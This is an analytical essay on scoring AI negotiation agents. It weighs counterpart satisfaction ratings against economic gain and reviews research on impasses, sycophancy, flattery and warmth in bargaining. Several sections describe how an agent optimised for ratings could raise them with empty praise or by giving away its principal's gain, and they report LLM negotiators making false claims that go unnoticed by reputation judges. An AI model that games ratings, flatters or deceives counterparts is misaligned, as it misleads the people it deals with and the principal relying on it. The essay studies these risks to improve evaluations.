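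The AI's ratings correlated with people's at *r* = 0.576, so they account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings (*r*² = 0.33). With 228 cases, the true correlation is probably between about 0.48 and 0.66. Some of the remaining variation is noise in how people answer questionnaires, which no rater could predict.

The correlation is too weak for judging a single negotiation, though the researchers describe it as strong and for some purposes it is. If an evaluator used the AI's rating to guess a person's, the typical error would still be about 82% as large as if the evaluator had guessed the average rating every time.

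Averaging over many negotiations reduces random errors, so an agent's average could be much more accurate than any one rating, but it doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. If the AI rates thanks and compliments more highly than people do, an agent that thanks everyone would be overrated in each of its 392 negotiations, and collecting another 1,000 ratings wouldn't correct its average. The reversed warmth scores in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* may be an example of this.

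Vaccaro and colleagues infer from the validation that the patterns in their competition probably reflect psychological dynamics that would also emerge among people. The two settings differ in ways that make this inference uncertain:

| | Validation | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who negotiated | A person with a person or an AI | Two AI agents |
| Who filled in the SVI as a rater | An AI with no negotiating instructions | An AI agent that had just negotiated |
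| Whose view it took | A particular person's | Its own, in an assigned role |
| Available check | That person's own answers | None |

Language models also write differently from people. In a human transcript, a short reply or a delayed concession may show that someone is annoyed. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini will often write "I appreciate your flexibility" regardless of how the negotiation is going, so the rater has less evidence to judge by.

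Impasses could also inflate the correlation. If many of the 228 cases ended in impasse, an AI could get a good correlation without understanding anything about how the person was treated. It would only need to give low ratings after an impasse and high ratings after a deal, since people are presumably happier with a deal. Reporting the correlation for completed deals alone would show whether this happened.

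An evaluator needs people and AI counterparts to agree about agents, not about individual conversations. A correlation over single transcripts doesn't show this, because it can be high even when the two rankings of agents disagree and modest when they agree. To test for agreement, people would have to negotiate with perhaps a few dozen of the competition's agents, taken from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. If the agents people liked best were also the ones AI counterparts rated highest, the ranking would be worth trusting.

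### Predicting how campers felt

Language models did worse in an earlier test, which used only negotiations that ended in a clear deal. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) gave several models 35 tasks based on recorded negotiations between people. In some tasks, the models read one of the campsite chats from one player's point of view and predicted either that player's or the other player's ratings of satisfaction and liking.

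GPT-4 was the best of the general models, but its predictions of satisfaction correlated only about 0.3 with the players' own ratings, and it sometimes classed satisfied players as dissatisfied. Its predictions of how the other player felt had a correlation of 0.39. These correlations account for about 9% and 15% of the variation, compared with 33% in the MIT validation.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might do better. The two tests also differ in other ways. An average of 16 answers is easier to predict than a single answer because it is less noisy. But the lower figures would also be expected if AI raters mainly detect whether there was a deal, since every negotiation in this test ended in one.

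GPT-4 also underestimated strong feelings. When players had liked their partner very much, it predicted a neutral or slightly favourable rating more than half the time. Ratings like these would make it hard to tell a negotiator people like very much from one they find acceptable. GPT-4o-mini's near-constant ratings after deals in the MIT competition may be a more extreme case of the same problem.

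Flan-T5, a much smaller model than GPT-4, did better on one measure. After training on examples from the task, it chose exactly the right category for the other player's feelings 50.5% of the time, the highest accuracy of any model tested. An evaluator with a few hundred human ratings could therefore use them to correct an AI rater as well as test it.

Part of the problem may be impossible to solve from the transcript alone. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that predictions improve when the model also knows the person's demographics and personality. If cheerful people rate everyone highly, for example, a model that sees only the conversation can't account for that, because it can't tell how cheerful the person was.

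### A forecast or a feeling

When GPT-4o-mini answers 6 to a question about trust, an evaluator can read the answer as a prediction that a person in that position would trust the agent, or as a report that the model itself trusts the agent. The MIT validation supports only the first reading, because it compared the answers of an AI asked to take a person's perspective with what that person felt.

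A higher correlation wouldn't be evidence that the model was satisfied. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing could learn that people resent threats without resenting them itself, just as someone who has never tasted coffee could learn to predict which coffees other people will like. A model that did have such feelings could also produce a low correlation, since its preferences could in principle be unlike ours. The SVI was designed for people. Its questions about losing face or feeling competent assume a self-image that lasts beyond the conversation, but each agent in the competition began every negotiation with no memory of its other negotiations.

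Vaccaro and colleagues sometimes write as though the agents had reactions, as when they describe opposing agents as perceiving an interaction as unsatisfactory. Their statistical results don't depend on whether the agents had any. The same finding could be written as "AI counterparts gave lower ratings," which doesn't imply that anyone was unhappy.

If a supplier uses an AI agent to decide whether to renew a contract, the retailer may want to know whether the agent's rating predicts its decision. Researchers could test this without settling whether AI agents have feelings, by having agents rate a counterpart and then choose whether to negotiate with it again or switch to another partner.

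## Weighing satisfaction against economic results in one score

An evaluator who has deal results and satisfaction ratings for several agents still has to choose one agent. Any weighted score sets how much of the principal's gain one more rating point is worth. How the score handles impasses can matter as much as that weight, because leaving them out can rank the worst agent first.

### Three agents and a price for satisfaction

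Suppose a company tests three agents on the same negotiations. Each negotiation has a surplus of 60 points for the two sides to divide, and an impasse counts as zero gain. Counterparts rate the agent from 1 to 7 after every negotiation.

| Agent | Deals | Gain per deal | Average gain, all negotiations | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 40 | 24 | 4.2 |
| B | 85% | 30 | 25.5 | 5.2 |
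| C | 95% | 20 | 19 | 5.8 |

B does better than A on both averages, so no score should rank A first. Choosing between B and C is harder because C's rating is 0.6 points higher, but it gains 6.5 fewer points for the company, a loss of about 10.8 points of gain per extra rating point.

A weighted sum settles the choice with a formula. To put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the evaluator divides the average gain by 60 and converts the rating with (rating − 1)/6. If *w* is the weight on gain, the score is:

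*w* × gain/60 + (1 − *w*) × (rating − 1)/6

The rescaled gains of A, B and C are 0.400, 0.425 and 0.317, and their rescaled ratings are 0.533, 0.700 and 0.800. B scores higher than A at every weight, but higher than C only if *w* exceeds 0.48.

In this formula, a rating point is worth 10(1 − *w*)/*w* points of gain. At equal weights that is 10 points, and at *w* = 0.25 it is 30, or half the entire surplus. Evaluators would do better to decide first how much gain a rating point should be worth and then calculate the weight, because "half the surplus for one rating point" is much easier to judge than "a weight of 0.25". The formula also values a rise from 2 to 3 as much as a rise from 6 to 7, but the first is worth far more if angry suppliers leave and delighted ones behave no differently from satisfied ones.

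A weight means little until the evaluator has fixed the scales. Another way to rescale is to give the worst agent in the test 0 and the best 1 on each measure. At a weight of 0.4, C wins on the original scales, but B wins on these, by 0.775 to 0.600. If the company then drops A from the test, C wins again, by 0.6 to 0.4, even though A had no chance of winning. This makes the method a bad way to pick a winner, though it is harmless for charting models' strengths, as Zhu and colleagues do.

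An evaluator can instead set a minimum rating and choose the agent with the highest gain among those that reach it. With a minimum of 5, B wins. With a minimum of 5.5, only C qualifies. Under this rule, no gain can make up for a rating below the minimum, and a higher rating earns no extra credit once an agent has reached it. This suits a principal who believes it owes counterparts decent treatment and wouldn't trade that duty for profit. But such a principal should probably apply the minimum to individual negotiations too, because an agent can average 5.2 and still treat a few counterparts terribly.

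Separate rankings for gain and satisfaction avoid setting an exchange rate between the two, so readers can decide how much each matters. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of price negotiations between language models, reports utility alongside a subjective measure that covers whether a party's demands were met and whether it wants to deal again. Adding up the ranks, however, ignores the size of the differences between agents. B comes first on gain and second on rating, which gives it the best total. That total would be the same if C's average gain were 23.9 instead of 19, even though C would then give up only 2.7 points of gain for each extra rating point.

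A Pareto frontier of agents, like the earlier one of deals, keeps the actual numbers. B and C are on it, but A isn't, because B beats A on both measures. The evaluator only has to assume that more gain and more satisfaction are both good, but still has to choose between B and C.

The methods can disagree even about agents on the frontier. Suppose agent D averages a gain of 21 and a rating of 5.4. Neither B nor C beats it on both measures, and it wins if the minimum rating is 5.3, but no weighted sum would choose it. Rejecting D is sensible if the company can use several agents, because assigning B to half its suppliers and C to the other half gives an average gain of 22.25 and a rating of 5.5, which beats D on both.

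### How impasses change the winner

Suppose the company instead calculates gain from completed deals only and leaves the ratings unchanged. The rescaled gains become 0.667, 0.500 and 0.333, and A scores highest whenever the weight on gain exceeds 0.5. The company would then be choosing an agent that fails to reach a deal in 40% of its negotiations, and the score would no longer include the cost of those failures.

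Leaving impasses out of the ratings as well makes this worse. If counterparts rate every impasse 1.8, the averages in the table imply that they rate completed deals 5.8 for both A and B and about 6.0 for C. A then scores highest whenever the weight on gain is above about 0.1. So the company should count an impasse as zero gain and include the rating of the counterpart who walked away.

The same reversal occurs in real tests. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, to compare 13 language models with simple rules that concede a fixed percentage at a time. Their main measure is surplus efficiency, the share of the available surplus that the agent captures, counting an impasse as zero. Where a deal is possible, surplus efficiency equals the agreement rate times the average share captured per deal.

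| Agent | Agreement rate | Share captured per deal | Surplus efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Rule that concedes 1% at a time | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the MIT competition, captured more value per deal than the 1% rule but much less overall. GLM-5.1 ranks first if only deals count, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first if impasses count too, but their margins of error overlap on both measures.

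Zhu and colleagues rank models in the PieArena benchmark by pie share, the fraction of the joint surplus that a side captures. An impasse creates no surplus to share, so they report deal rates separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher pie share than GPT-4.1 (48.9% to 48.1%) but closed only 84.3% of its negotiations, while GPT-4.1 closed 95.8%. If impasses counted as zero, GPT-4.1 would lead with an average of about 46% to Gemini's 41%.

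Counting every impasse as a failure is also wrong, because sometimes no deal would benefit both sides. In a third of TERMS-Bench negotiations, the buyer's maximum price is below the seller's minimum. Zhang and colleagues score these cases separately and treat any agreement as an error. Twelve of the 13 models never made this error, and the other made it about once in 600 negotiations.

A satisfaction score could reward agents for accepting bad deals in such cases. In the chair negotiations of the MIT competition, a deal raised the counterpart's rating by about 2.3 points. At equal weights in the three-agent example, 2.3 rating points count as much as 23 points of gain. An agent could therefore accept a deal 20 points worse than its principal's BATNA and still improve its score. Evaluators should leave ratings out of these cases and check only whether the agent walked away.

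### Buying ratings with the principal's money

An agent that has already offered enough to get a deal can keep conceding and become more popular. To measure what this costs, an evaluator can compare two versions of an agent that face the same counterparts:

price per rating point = (gain of the firmer version − gain of the softer version) / (rating of the softer version − rating of the firmer version)

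In the three-agent example, moving from A to B has a negative price. B concedes 10 more points per deal than A, but it closes so many more deals that the company gains overall while also getting a higher rating. Moving from B to C reduces the company's economic result. C concedes another 10 points in the 85% of negotiations that B would have closed anyway, which loses 8.5 points per negotiation on average, and its additional deals bring back only 2. The net loss is 6.5 points for a gain of 0.6 rating points, which gives the earlier price of 10.8 points per rating point.

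An agent trained to maximise a weighted sum of the two measures would learn to give up some of its principal's gain for a higher counterpart rating whenever the trade raised the sum. At equal weights, it would give up as many as 10 points of gain for each rating point. Perhaps nobody intended this, and the principal might not notice, since its agent would be closing deals and getting excellent reviews.

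Whether it is worth giving up points for a better rating depends on what the rating brings in later. In the box example, giving up 20 points a year to move from the lopsided deal to the trade is worthwhile if it raises the chance of renewal from less than about 83% to 90%. The studies of ratings and later dealings don't show how much a one-point increase in the rating raises the chance of renewal, so a retailer would have to estimate this from its own records.

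How much an agent must give up to make its counterpart more satisfied can differ enormously between settings. In the experiment with books, hats and balls, the fair agents pleased people more without earning significantly fewer points. Among completed deals in the MIT competition, ratings hardly changed with the price of the chair, so an agent could have given away most of its surplus and barely improved its ratings.

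### Concessions that get something back

An agent may concede because it expects something in return, or because it knows what the other side wants. Cosentino and colleagues tried to separate these two reasons by having language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. They told neither side, one side or both sides what the other cared about most, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

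They measured two things each time an agent revised its offer. The first is the concession towards the counterpart:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

The sum covers the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about its counterpart. Δ is the change in the offer on a term, and *d* is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the counterpart prefers. The second measure, the agent's own gain *g*, is the average change on its most important terms, where changes in its favour are positive. A strategic revision has both *c* and *g* above zero. A retailer's agent that raises its offered price per box and asks for faster delivery in return would qualify, but one that only raises the price would be accommodating the supplier.

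When the models conceded on something the counterpart wanted, as they often did, their own gain in the same revision was typically near zero or negative. Looking at single revisions could overstate the problem, because a negotiator may concede now and get something in return in the next round. The final contracts are better evidence of whether that happened. When sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead.

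Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average utility by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's drop could be due to chance, given the reported standard errors, but it's striking that the information didn't help the seller.

This result also depends on how impasses are counted. The share of negotiations ending without a deal rose from 13% to 22%, and the utilities appear to be averages over completed deals. If impasses count as zero, the buyer's average barely changes (0.566 without the information and 0.561 with it), while the seller's falls from 0.388 to 0.314. The informed seller was more generous in the deals it made, but it may also have made fewer of them, so neither side gained on average. With only 100 negotiations per condition, the rise in impasses could be due to chance.

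Cosentino and colleagues didn't collect ratings, but buyers who got more for nothing would presumably have been pleased with the seller, which would then have looked like a good negotiator by its satisfaction score. Reporting *c* and *g* next to the rating would help show whether an agent pleased its counterparts through trades or through giveaways.

Instructing an agent to trade may not be enough to improve its deals. In a second experiment, both sides had to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. Among informed agents, this brought deals no closer to the Pareto frontier, and the impasse rate rose from 13% to 20%.

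### Reputation in PieArena

To measure reputation in PieArena, Zhu and colleagues have a separate language model read the transcript and judge how suitable each negotiator is for repeat business. The judge gives scores from 0 to 100 for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and the negotiator's reputation score is the average of the five. Each score starts at 50 and should move only when the transcript contains evidence.

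A frontier works well on these results. Across all the scenarios in which models played each other, GPT-5 had the highest pie share, 58.2%, and a reputation of 64.1. Only GPT-5.2 had a higher reputation, 64.4, and the difference is within the margin of error. Every other model scored lower than GPT-5 on both measures. An evaluator could therefore choose GPT-5 without deciding how to weigh reputation against pie share, unless a 0.3-point difference in reputation matters a great deal.

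Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 deals while controlling for which models were negotiating, and found that the side with the better reputation tended to get less of the pie. A 10-point advantage in reputation went with a pie share about 2.3 percentage points lower. Stronger models can be better at both bargaining and making a good impression, so an evaluator who only compares different models could miss that any one model gives up some profit when it makes a better impression.

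The 2.3 points are an association and may not equal what an agent would have to give up for a better reputation. Conceding could improve a reputation, but the judge is also instructed to mark down ultimatums and one-sided demands, which are ways of claiming more.

The reputation scores are a poor check on honesty. A different judge, which could see each side's private instructions, counted false factual claims. Gemini 3 Pro made the most, about 0.40 per message, and had the third-highest reputation. Grok 3 Mini made the fewest, 0.06 per message, and had the lowest reputation. Across the 13 models, the rate of false claims and reputation correlate at about 0.7, perhaps because more capable models both bluff more and write more considerate messages. The reputation judge has to cap integrity at 35 for clear deception, but it sees only the transcript, so it can't tell a false claim about a budget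 from a true one, and neither could a counterpart.

### The case for counting only the money

Many researchers leave satisfaction out of their scores. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, scores agents on how often they agree, how long they take and how much of the possible surplus they realise. Even a composite score may exclude the counterpart's satisfaction. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) combines measures such as bargaining power and whether the buyer got the product it wanted, so the "overall satisfaction" it refers to is the agent's own.

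Anyone can recalculate an economic gain from the contract, whereas a satisfaction rating depends on who gives it. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart follows fixed rules, and its chance of accepting depends on the offer, its own urgency, the time left and the agent's concessions so far. If an agent does badly, researchers can find out why without having to consider the counterpart's mood.

Economic measures can also cover some of what satisfaction is meant to capture. In the supply-chain study, agents realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but only 66.2% once the researchers included the cost of delay. An evaluator worried about tiresome haggling could therefore deduct points for delay instead of asking whether the counterpart was annoyed. If goodwill leads to renewals, an evaluator could run a series of negotiations and add up the profits. Zhang and colleagues have a version of TERMS-Bench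 in which agents carry cash and beliefs from one negotiation to the next. Such a test could measure the value of goodwill directly if counterparts remembered how an agent had treated them.

This argument is convincing for a principal that cares about ratings only as a forecast of later profits, because measuring those profits directly is better whenever it's practical.

### The case that money rewards exploitation

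A score based only on the agent's gain is highest when the counterpart gets almost nothing, so an agent that leaves a supplier a reasonable profit scores lower. In TERMS-Bench, a perfect surplus efficiency of 1 means the agent took the entire surplus. Cosentino and colleagues likewise describe the strategic ideal as pushing the partner to the least it would accept.

The problem goes beyond uneven splits. In one set of TERMS-Bench negotiations, the counterpart is in more of a hurry than usual, and Zhang and colleagues say they chose this to test exploitation of time pressure. Noticing that a seller is in a hurry is a bargaining skill, but a company might not want its agent to use it on a small supplier that needs cash to pay its staff.

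Lying, too, is associated with slightly larger gains. In PieArena's multi-issue deals, a negotiator that told one more lie per message than its opponent got a pie share about 3.2 percentage points higher, other things being equal. This does not show that lying caused the gain, but an evaluator who looks at gains alone would count any profit from lying as skill.

Adding the counterpart's satisfaction to the score would penalize only the exploitation that the counterpart notices. A principal that objects to deception could instead have a judge with access to the agent's private instructions count the agent's false claims. The principal could then reject any agent that makes them, regardless of its earnings or counterpart ratings.

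## Raising ratings by flattery and warmth

An agent can raise its ratings by conceding more, but its principal then gets a worse deal. If it could raise them with pleasant words alone, it would look better without giving the counterpart anything of value. People do rate a computer more highly when it praises them or takes their side, at least when it is supposed to be helping them. This may not hold in bargaining. In one experiment, human buyers who made the same opening offer in friendlier words paid more in the end, and the sellers were not measurably happier.

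### From praise to a higher score

In the lopsided box deal, at $1.10 and one week, the supplier gains only 10 points over its BATNA, and its sales manager gives the polite agent an overall score of 5.0. Suppose the agent makes the same offers in the same order, but also tells the manager that nobody knows the packaging business better or drives a harder bargain.

The manager may like the agent more for this. If so, he will probably give it better relationship and process ratings. Praise for his bargaining could also raise his score on the self subscale directly, by making him feel more competent as a negotiator.

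He could also rate the deal itself higher. He doesn't know how much the retailer gained, so the remark about his hard bargaining is one of his few clues to how good the deal is, and in this case it is misleading.

If all four subscales rose by half a point, the overall score would go from 5.0 to 5.5, and the supplier would still have its 10 points. With equal weights in the three-agent example, an evaluator would count that half point as much as a 5-point gain for the principal.

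Any of these steps could fail. The manager might recognize the praise as flattery, or like the agent and still resent the terms. Correlations between the SVI's subscales can't show whether praise raises the rating of the deal, because a good deal can also make the other side seem nicer. To test this, researchers have to vary the agent's wording while keeping its offers the same.

### Praise from a computer

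*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether flattery works when it comes from a machine. In the experiment, 41 people did a cooperative task with a computer. One group received praise they believed reflected their work, another received praise they knew had nothing to do with it, and a third received neutral feedback.

Both groups that received praise felt better, thought they had done better, and rated the computer more favourably than the group that received neutral feedback. Baseless praise had about the same effect as praise that people believed. So a supplier who knows that an agent compliments everybody might still respond to the compliment.

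However, the experiment had only about 14 people per group, so it could detect only large effects and can't show that the two kinds of praise are equally effective. The computer was also a partner in the task, so participants had no reason to suspect its motives.

*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer and did better work, and there was some evidence of retaliation. These results are closer to what a principal wants from goodwill, since they concern effort and not just opinions. But people made that effort after the computer had helped them, and an agent that only gives compliments provides no such help.

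### Chatbots that take the user's side

AI researchers call a language model sycophantic if it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too much. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot more sycophantic.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that optimising models for immediate user satisfaction may unintentionally make them more sycophantic. Training a negotiation agent on counterparts' ratings would carry the same risk.

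Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery affects ratings by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. The model endorsed what half of them had done. On 7-point scales, these people rated its responses 0.46 points higher for quality than the others did and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They also trusted it about 0.4 points more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same result for quality.

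Another experiment, with 804 people, varied the content and style of a model's reply separately. Each person imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised the ratings, but the warm style had no significant overall effect on perceived quality or on willingness to return. This is some evidence against the idea that an agent can win people over by tone alone.

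Flattery may also look more effective in these experiments than it is, because it was compared with a model that disapproved of people's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come partly from people disliking criticism.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this reading. It compared an ordinary AI model with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. People were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 vs. 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 vs. 4.26). Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one on either rating.

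Extra flattery may add nothing, or the ordinary model may already have been flattering. The second explanation is plausible, because Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Either way, a company would probably raise its agent's ratings more by making a blunt agent civil than by adding flattery to a civil one.

Some SVI questions are probably easier to influence than others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most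 useful advice. The SVI's process questions about listening and considering the other side's wishes are close to "it understood me", so flattery could raise those ratings even if the counterpart judges the deal realistically.

### Why counterparts differ from users

Flattery should have less effect in a negotiation than in an ordinary chatbot conversation. A supplier knows that the retailer's agent works for the retailer, so a compliment looks like a tactic, whereas a chatbot's user has no obvious reason to think that the chatbot gains when the user loses. The response to baseless praise in *Silicon sycophants* suggests that flattery may still have some effect even when it looks like a tactic.

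The sycophancy that raised ratings is also harder to use in bargaining. Cheng and colleagues' model told people they were in the right. A supplier's main claim is that its price is fair, and an agent that agrees gives up its best argument for a lower price. It could agree on smaller points, such as that paper costs have risen or that the boxes are unusually well made, but those are also reasons to pay more.

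In the live chats, having the model take their side also made people rate themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. A supplier who becomes surer that its demand is fair may concede less, so flattery could raise the agent's rating while worsening its principal's deal. That is a guess, because the people in these chats were discussing personal conflicts, not prices.

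Feeling understood seems more likely to raise ratings among counterparts as well as users. An agent can show that it understands a supplier's problem with rush orders without promising to pay for it. The supplier may be pleased simply because many buyers wouldn't have listened.

Counterparts who distrust an agent may rate it lower and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering AI but not how much it swayed them. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when they told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a human. People rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher when it was labelled human, but endorsement raised the ratings and changed people's judgments under both labels. So telling counterparts that they are dealing with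 an AI may lower all of its ratings without making it harder for flattery to raise them.

### Warm words in price negotiations

In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (2019), Jeong, Minson and colleagues paired 196 people to negotiate by text chat over an antique sugar bowl. They told half of the buyers to be warm and friendly and the other half to be tough and firm, but required every buyer to open at $250. Sellers received no instructions about style, and both sides earned a bonus for a better price.

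The researchers excluded 28 of the 98 pairs, mostly because of software problems, which left 38 warm buyers and 32 tough ones. The ratings below are on 5-point scales.

| | Warm buyers | Tough buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's first counteroffer | $471 | $414 |
| Final price | $397 | $347 |
| Seller enjoyed the interaction | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| Seller satisfied with the price | 3.46 | 3.16 |
| Seller satisfied with the negotiation | 3.70 | 3.42 |
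| Seller would like this buyer as a teammate | 3.19 | 3.48 |
| Seller would like this buyer as an opponent | 3.24 | 2.81 |

The differences in the counteroffer and the price are statistically significant, but none of the differences in ratings are. Sellers countered the same opening offer with a demand $57 higher when it was worded warmly. Jeong and colleagues think sellers took politeness as a sign of weakness. Outside readers judged the warm opening messages to be much less dominant, which supports this explanation.

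The ratings are more surprising than the price. Sellers who faced a warm buyer got kinder words and about $50 more, and either should have made them happier, but their satisfaction with the negotiation was only 0.28 points higher. If that difference is real, the warm buyers paid about $180 per rating point. But the sample is small, and the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.7. The study is therefore better evidence that warmth cost buyers money than that it doesn't please people.

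An evaluator should ask counterparts whether they would want the agent as a teammate, as well as whether they would negotiate with it again, because they may prefer an opponent who seems easy to beat. In the last two rows, sellers leaned towards wanting the warm buyer as an opponent and the tough one as a teammate, which fits that explanation. Neither difference is significant, so testing this would need a larger study.

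Jeong and colleagues also tested the two styles on 775 people selling phones on Craigslist. Each seller received a warm or a tough message offering 80% of the asking price. About 31% of sellers in both groups were willing to lower the price. Those sellers agreed to 75% of the requested discount on average after a tough message and 66% after a warm one.

The researchers value this difference at $35 per phone, which seems too high. The average phone cost $435, so the requested discount was about $87, and 9% of that is about $8. The result is in the same direction as in the laboratory, but the saving is small.

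Warmth didn't keep the Craigslist sellers engaged either. They ignored 54% of the warm messages and 45% of the tough ones, although they explicitly refused the tough ones more often. In the MIT competition, however, warm agents reached more deals. A seller with a popular phone can easily ignore a stranger's email, whereas the AI agents in the competition had to answer until one of them ended the negotiation.

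People who only read the messages expected warmth to work much better than it did. Jeong and colleagues showed the buyers' opening messages to 103 people, who predicted that sellers would rate their enjoyment 1.06 points higher on a 5-point scale when negotiating with the warm buyers. The sellers' actual ratings differed by 0.03 points. Another 144 people saw pairs of messages and earned money for guessing which buyer got the better price. When they picked the warm message, they were right 33% of the time.

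Each seller met only one buyer, but readers saw warm and tough messages together, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Still, the gap between readers' and sellers' ratings suggests that scoring an agent's manner from transcripts can mislead. A seller who is busy bargaining may notice politeness less than a reader does. An AI judge could make the same mistake as the readers.

One of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of data fraud in other work, which she denies. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origins of data in papers she co-wrote, that she wasn't involved in collecting data for any of this paper's studies. In November 2023, one of the three announced an independent audit of the paper.

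### Politeness when there is more to trade

Warm words may do better when a negotiation covers several issues. Terada, Okazoe and Gratch (2021), in *Effect of politeness strategies in dialogue on negotiation outcomes*, had 106 people negotiate over several issues with one of three software agents. One used positive politeness, which shows regard for the other person. Another used off-record politeness, which hints at a demand instead of stating it, as in "we've been struggling with late deliveries". The third wasn't polite.

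The agent that hinted got larger concessions from people, while positive politeness led to fairer agreements. People were comfortable exploiting the agent that lacked politeness. Rudeness didn't protect this agent as toughness had protected the sugar-bowl buyers, perhaps because people felt no obligation to an uncivil machine.

These results concern the negotiated terms, not people's ratings. But they show that an evaluator can't treat politeness as a single variable, since one kind helped the agent claim more and another led to a more even split. If people also liked the agent that hinted, a satisfaction score would reward it for getting more out of them.

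Research on human negotiators is similarly mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan contrast the results of Jeong and colleagues with those of an earlier study by Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson, in which strategic displays of positive emotion made deals and concessions more likely. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest that each study covers only a small part of the range of combinations of warmth and dominance. A cheerful negotiator may do better by holding firm on price than by sounding eager to buy.

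### Therapist 2.0

Therapist 2.0, the best-known warm agent from the MIT competition, combined friendliness with self-interest. Its prompt said that it was a therapist, not a negotiator, and that "your goal over anything else is to build rapport", but also instructed it to use everything it learned from active listening to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". MIT Sloan reports that the agent was effective at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving its counterparts with high subjective value.

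The instructions are about listening rather than compliments, and listening can help both sides, although this looks like a clear case of gaming a rating. If the agent sympathetically asks the box supplier's sales manager what has been difficult this year, he might answer that fast delivery is easy but margins are thin. The agent could then propose the trade, which gives each side 60 points.

The manager might instead admit that the company needs an order by Friday to pay its staff. The agent could then hold out for the lopsided deal, which leaves the supplier with 30. The manager would have had the same pleasant conversation in both cases, and he might well give the same process and relationship ratings because he doesn't know how the agent used his answer.

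*The Dark Side of Rapport* (2011) found that high rapport between human negotiators increased their satisfaction, trust and willingness to work together again, but also increased unethical behaviour. Reminding them that their actions could affect their reputation in the long run reduced the unethical behaviour and preserved the benefits. Satisfaction can therefore rise along with unethical behaviour, which a satisfaction survey would not detect.

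Therapist 2.0's results don't show how it used what it learned. It could have created high value and earned good ratings simply by reaching many deals.

MIT Sloan credits the agent's success to its combination of warmth and dominance. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining the two traits had no significant effect on any outcome beyond the sum of their separate effects. So the agent is an example of friendliness and good terms going together, but it isn't evidence that the combination itself helps.

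### Telling useful warmth from empty praise

An agent that asks questions can uncover trades, and one that refuses considerately may keep a counterpart talking until they reach a deal. A counterpart who rates the agent higher for either behavior has benefited from it, whereas flattery such as "You drive a hard bargain" normally gives the counterpart only a moment's pleasure.

In the MIT competition transcripts, Vaccaro and colleagues found that questions, thanks and positive language all went with more deals and higher ratings. Lopes and Hastie (2021), in *The Language of Persuasion, Negotiation and Trust*, likewise found that gratitude was important for successful negotiations. But negotiators usually thank each other once they have agreed, so some of the thanks may be a result of the deal rather than a cause, and the two are hard to separate in the competition transcripts. Counting only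 the thanks that come before the final offer would be a better test.

An experiment could settle the matter more directly by separating an agent's words from its offers, as the IAGO platform already does. People would negotiate over several issues with one of four versions of the same agent:

| | No praise | Praise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | Plain agent | Compliments only |
| Questions | Asks what matters to the person and uses the answers | Does both |

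All four versions would concede at the same pace and in the same order, since the order of offers can affect satisfaction too. The two versions that ask questions would use the answers only to choose which issues to trade. The messages should be about equally long, because people might otherwise reward effort. Afterwards, each person would fill in the full SVI, and the researchers would compare the subscale scores with the points each side earned.

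| Effect of adding praise or questions | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Higher ratings, same points and deal rate for the counterpart | The words raised the score and did nothing else |
| Higher ratings and more points for the counterpart | The agent found better trades |
| Higher ratings and more deals, similar terms | The words kept people negotiating |
| Higher ratings and fewer points for the counterpart | Pleasant words disguised a worse deal |

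The third result would complicate the distinction, because even an empty compliment is useful if it keeps someone from walking away from a deal that benefits them.

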